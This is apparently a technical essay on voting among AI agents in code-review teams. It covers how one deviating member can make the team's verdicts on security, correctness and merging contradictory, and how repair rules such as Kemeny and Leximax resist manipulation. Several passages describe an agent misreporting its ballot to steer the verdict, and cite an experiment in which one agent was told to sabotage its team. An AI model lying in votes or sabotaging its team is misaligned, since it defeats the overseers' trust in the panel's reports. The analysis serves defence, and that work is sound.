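| Middle two | Newcomer votes 111 | Newcomer votes 100 | Newcomer votes 010 | Newcomer votes 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 and 100 | 111 | 100 | 110 (inconsistent) | 100 |
| 111 and 010 | 111 | 110 (inconsistent) | 010 | 010 |
| 111 and 000 | 111 | 100 | 010 | 000 |
| 100 and 010 | 110 (inconsistent) | 100 | 010 | 000 |
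| 100 and 000 | 100 | 100 | 000 | 000 |
| 010 and 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 | 000 |

The newcomer has the most influence when the middle two members vote 111 and 000, because its ballot then becomes the verdict. That verdict is always consistent, however. The verdict can be contradictory only if the middle two agree on some propositions and disagree on others.

Adding a newcomer to an odd number of aligned members can't cause a contradiction. With 2m + 1 aligned members and a newcomer, a majority takes m + 2 votes. If the median member rejects a proposition, at most m aligned members accept it, so it gets at most m + 1 votes even with the newcomer's support. The team therefore accepts only propositions that the median member accepts. The newcomer can create ties, though, and breaking them carelessly could still lead to a contradiction.

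### Two teams of seven

Suppose two teams of six aligned reviewers each gain a seventh who votes 010. The teams differ in only one ballot.

| | Aligned members | Middle two | Votes for p, q, r out of seven | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled team | 111, 111, 111, 111, 100, 000 | 111 and 111 | 5, 5, 4 | 111 |
| Split team | 111, 111, 111, 100, 100, 000 | 111 and 100 | 5, 4, 3 | 110 |

The settled team would have merged the change even without the newcomer. Before the newcomer arrived, the split team accepted p by five votes to one but tied three to three on q and r. The newcomer breaks both ties, in favour of q (security) and against r (merging), which produces the contradiction. Any other consistent ballot from the newcomer would have given a consistent result, either 111 or 100.

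The newcomer may be right. If the change is in fact secure but does the wrong thing, the newcomer is the only member of either team to judge all three propositions correctly, but the settled team still outvotes it.

### Several deviating members

A similar reduction works for t deviating members in a team with an odd total n, as long as they are a minority. When the n − t aligned members are lined up, the central t + 1 form a block with (n − 2t − 1)/2 members on each side. If the whole block agrees on a proposition, at least one side votes the same way, which makes at least (n + 1)/2 votes, a majority. If the block is divided, one side votes yes and the other votes no, so their votes cancel out. The verdict is therefore the majority verdict of the 2t + 1 judgment sets held by the block and the deviating members.

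If the central t + 1 aligned members make identical judgments, the deviating members cannot change the outcome. Comparing the two members at the ends of this block is enough to check whether the judgments are identical, because alignment guarantees that wherever those two agree, everyone between them agrees too. If the two differ on a proposition, the deviating members can decide it either way by voting together.

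The settled team can withstand one deviating member but not always two. If one of its four members who voted 111 also switches to 010, five aligned members remain, and the central three vote 111, 111 and 100. The team then accepts p by four votes to three and q by five to two, but rejects r by four to three.

### How team size affects the risk

The earlier model of copies that err independently illustrates how much damage one unusual member can do. Suppose a change deserves merging and each copy misjudges each premise 10% of the time. The table shows how often the verdict is inconsistent when every agent is such a copy and when one agent always votes 010.

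| Agents | All copies | One agent always votes 010 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 14.6% |
| 7 | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 11 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The unusual agent multiplies the rate by roughly three or more, but the rate falls as the team grows because the other agents become more likely to give 111 a majority on their own. If the others share their errors, as Kohli found that models often do, they will more often vote the same way, and one member then can't change the result even when it is wrong.

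### Repairing the split team's verdict

The split team accepts p and q but rejects r, so it needs a repair rule. If it derives r from its votes on p and q, it merges the change. The newcomer voted against merging, but its vote for q broke the tie on security and caused the merge. If it had voted against all three propositions (000), the team would have accepted only p (100) and rejected the change.

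If the team keeps its vote on r instead, it rejects the change by four votes to three. It must then drop its finding on p or on q. If it drops the one with the smaller majority, it records the code as insecure, although four of the seven members think it is secure.

Distance-minimising rules treat premises and conclusion alike. The Kemeny rule, also called the median rule, picks the consistent verdict with the smallest total Hamming distance to the members' ballots, which is the one that agrees with the most individual answers. The Slater rule keeps as many of the majority's judgments as consistency allows, regardless of the size of each majority.

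| Possible verdict | Individual answers it agrees with, out of 21 | Majority judgments it keeps, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 12 | 2 |
| 100 | 12 | 2 |
| 010 | 10 | 2 |
| 000 | 9 | 1 |

The Kemeny rule ties between 111 and 100, and the Slater rule ties between 111, 100 and 010. Neither settles whether to merge.

Both are what Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, call additive majority rules. Such a rule gives each proposition a score that never falls as its votes increase, scores any majority above any minority, and picks the consistent judgment set with the highest total. The Leximax rule, also in this family, gives larger majorities absolute priority over smaller ones. It also ties between 111 and 100, because each contains one judgment with five votes, one with four and one with three.

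The same tie occurs whenever one newcomer causes a contradiction in an otherwise aligned code-review team. The two middle members disagree on two propositions, and the newcomer sides with each of them once, each time producing a one-vote majority. Every additive majority rule then ties the two middle members' ballots for first place. The team therefore has to choose a tie-break in advance, and if one of the middle members votes 111, the tie-break determines whether the team merges the change.

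Weighting the propositions differently is one way to break the tie. In *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, Nehring and Pivato (2018) argue that equal weights for premises and conclusions look arbitrary, and they extend the Kemeny rule to unequal weights. If p and q have equal weight in the split team, giving r slightly more leads to 100, and giving it slightly less leads to 111. For a code review, extra weight on r seems sensible if merging a bad change does more harm than delaying a good one.

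In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) offer a standard for judging repairs. A consistent verdict is admissible if no other consistent verdict keeps the same majority judgments and at least one more. The admissible verdicts are exactly those that the fixed-order voting described earlier can produce. For the split team, they are 111, 100 and 010. The verdict 000 is not admissible because it keeps only the rejection of r, whereas 100 keeps that and the acceptance of p.

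Nehring and colleagues also warn against some rules that seem similar. Suppose a team minimises the total of the squared distances, and four agents vote 111 while three vote 000. The verdict 111 scores 27, but 100 and 010 score only 19 each, so the team rejects a merge that most members support and adopts a verdict that nobody voted for. If an agenda has at least one consistent judgment set strictly between two others, the Kemeny rule is the only rule minimising a power of the Hamming distance that always keeps a consistent majority verdict. The code-review agenda meets this condition because 100 lies between 111 and 000.

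### Majority-strategyproofness

A repair rule can give members a reason to cause contradictions. Suppose a team follows the majority verdict when it is consistent and otherwise falls back on 000. Three agents judge 111, 100 and 000, so the majority verdict is 100 if all vote honestly. If the third agent votes 010 instead, the majority verdict becomes inconsistent and the team falls back on 000, which is what that agent believes.

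Botan and Endriss call a rule majority-strategyproof if no single agent can gain by misreporting when the honest profile, the profile that results from the lie, or both have a consistent majority verdict. This improves on the conditional notion described earlier, which did not cover lies that break the pattern. Under a majority-strategyproof rule, if the honest profile is aligned, an agent cannot gain even by submitting a false ballot that makes the profile unaligned.

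They prove that every additive majority rule, including the Kemeny, Slater and Leximax rules, has this property under the following conditions:

1. The number of agents is odd, and all ballots are complete and consistent.
2. Each agent has Hamming preferences, so it cares equally about every proposition.
3. When a rule returns several tied verdicts, each agent is cautious, optimistic or pessimistic in comparing them with a single verdict. An optimistic agent looks at the best of the tied verdicts and a pessimistic one at the worst. A cautious agent prefers the tied set when every verdict in it is at least as good as the single one, and prefers the single one when it is at least as good as all of them.

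The proof compares how far different verdicts are from the agent's judgments. As shown earlier, an agent's lie can only move the majority verdict away from that agent's own judgments. If the new majority verdict is inconsistent, an additive majority rule may move the verdict back towards the agent's judgments, but never by more than the lie moved it away. In the example, voting 010 under the Kemeny rule produces a tie between 111, 100 and 010. Each of these differs from the third agent's judgments on at least one proposition, as does the honest verdict, so the agent gains nothing. The proof covers each tied verdict separately, so the result also holds with a fixed tie-break.

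The second condition matters more. If the third agent cares mainly about p and the tie-break favours 010, lying gets p rejected, the outcome the agent wants. The guarantee also doesn't cover a lie that turns one contradictory profile into another. Botan and Endriss report that the Kemeny and Slater rules can be manipulated this way on large enough agendas, and they show the same for Leximax.

Some other rules offer weaker protection. The rule that returns every admissible verdict is majority-strategyproof for cautious agents that make only the comparisons caution requires. Under this rule, pessimistic agents can sometimes gain by creating a consistent majority, and optimistic agents by destroying one. The Ranked Agenda rule, which accepts propositions in order of their majorities, is also majority-strategyproof for these cautious agents. The Dodgson rule, which changes as few individual answers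 as possible until the majority verdict is consistent, is not majority-strategyproof for any of these types of agent.

A team that uses an additive majority rule can also check the submitted ballots after the vote. If their majority verdict is consistent, no single agent with Hamming preferences could have gained by misreporting. This doesn't rule out honest mistakes, joint misreporting or an agent that wants a verdict it believes to be false.

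### When members can't see the other votes

So far, the manipulating agent has known how everyone else would vote. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, study an agent that knows less and lies only if, as far as it knows, the lie might help and can't hurt. They prove that if a rule is strategy-proof when agents have some amount of information, it remains so when they have less.

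How much this helps the premise-based procedure depends on the agents' preferences. If they have Hamming preferences, the procedure is strategy-proof even when they know every vote, provided that the only conclusion holds exactly when all the premises do. In the code review, an agent that changes the verdict by lying about q loses on q and can gain only on r. Botan and Endriss show that strategy-proofness can fail when there is a second conclusion. If the team also derives "p and q are both true or both false", an agent in the failing profile can lose on one premise and gain on both conclusions.

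Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that hiding the other members' votes does not prevent manipulation by an agent who cares only about r. The agent's best ballot on the premises, described earlier, is the same however the others vote.

Agents that care first about the conclusion and then about the premises fall between these extremes. Suppose the split team votes only on p and q, and the newcomer, which judges 010, has these preferences. If it can see the other votes, it knows that p will pass and that its vote decides q, so it votes against both premises and stops the merge. If it can't see them, p might fail anyway, and a false vote on q would then make the team reject q, which the newcomer believes, without affecting the merge. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that hiding the votes on two premises is enough to keep these agents honest, even if they know all the other votes.

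If a team adopts its most common ballot, keeping ballots secret removes the incentive to lie in all but small teams. But if it adopts the submitted ballot that is closest on average to all the ballots, some members can still manipulate the result without knowing any other votes.

A team should therefore collect all the ballots before showing any to its agents. This protection may be weaker for copies of one model, because a copy can guess the others' votes from its own judgment. An agent willing to take risks may also lie when lying will probably help it, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

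### Experiments with a faulty or different member

Several recent experiments put a faulty or differently built agent into a team, but none appears to have tested whether verdicts on connected propositions were consistent. The teams answered one question at a time, gave scores, ranked items or tried to agree on a single value.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence about a changed vote. Seven language models judged whether each of 3,241 pieces of code was correct, and Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running some of the code's tests. One replacement can change a majority verdict only if the vote was four to three, as it was in 16.2% of cases. When Shu added two more judges, the share decided by one vote fell to 11.7%.

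Replacing a randomly chosen judge raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%, and the whole gain came from close votes. The original panel was right in only 62.1% of those cases, so a single member has the most influence where the others are least reliable. The replacement was unusually good, since its verdicts were right 87.6% of the time and its tests were part of the suite that defined correctness. A worse replacement could lower accuracy in the same cases. Even without a replacement, a close vote can flip because a judge's verdict can change when the same call is repeated. In a small sample of judges' verdicts on close cases, three of 15 changed at least once over five repeated calls.

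Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams of agents that discuss a problem before taking a majority vote. When they told one agent to sabotage the team, the team's performance fell only slightly, which they attribute to the agents' tendency to compromise. This tendency also holds teams back when there is no saboteur. On knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, teams of four scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, even when the agents knew who the expert was. Larger teams diluted expertise further. Compromise can therefore reduce the influence of a newcomer that is right, as well as that of a saboteur.

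The reduction to three ballots assumes that the newcomer doesn't affect how the others vote, which may not hold if they see its ballot. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models went along with a wrong answer given by some or all of their seven peers. One dissenter made little difference to models with at most 4 billion parameters, which went along 27.8% of the time when the peers were unanimous and 29.2% when one dissented. When four dissented, the rate was 3.5%. For models with at least 27 billion parameters, the corresponding rates were 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.3%.

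Sharing opinions can also spread a mistake through the team. In *POIROT* (2026), a team with a fault in one component voted on which component was to blame. When the agents first read one another's self-assessments, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0–39% to 30–79%, depending on the model and the benchmark. In a simulated trading firm, most agents mentioned the same analyst, and the team began to blame that analyst for faults elsewhere. The team's accuracy at finding the fault collapsed for most types of fault.

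Teams that need full agreement are more fragile than teams that vote. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested whether 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model, could settle on one value while faulty agents tried to stop them. The chance of agreement fell steadily as the number of faulty agents rose. A filter against extreme proposals restored it to about 100%, though the faulty agents didn't know about the filter. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that agreement was unreliable even without faulty agents and became less likely in larger groups. A few faulty agents made agreement rarer still, mostly because the discussion stalled rather than because the group settled on a corrupted value. A larger team may therefore be safer when it votes but slower to reach unanimity.

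Members can also deviate because of technical failures. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, studied panels of models that score responses. The software records an unreadable answer as all zeros, which happened to 0.6% of answers across 13 models on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, and to up to 33% of the smallest model's answers on multilingual prompts. They show that a faulty judge can pull an average score arbitrarily far, whereas faulty members can overturn a yes-or-no vote only if they make up at least half the panel. That threshold assumes that the sound members agree and applies to one question at a time; in the split team, one member in seven was enough to cause a contradiction.

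Recording an unreadable code review as 000 would not make the majority's judgments inconsistent, because adding 000 ballots to an aligned code-review profile never breaks its alignment. But each of these ballots counts as a vote against merging, and the agent may have wanted to merge, so it is better to ask the agent again.
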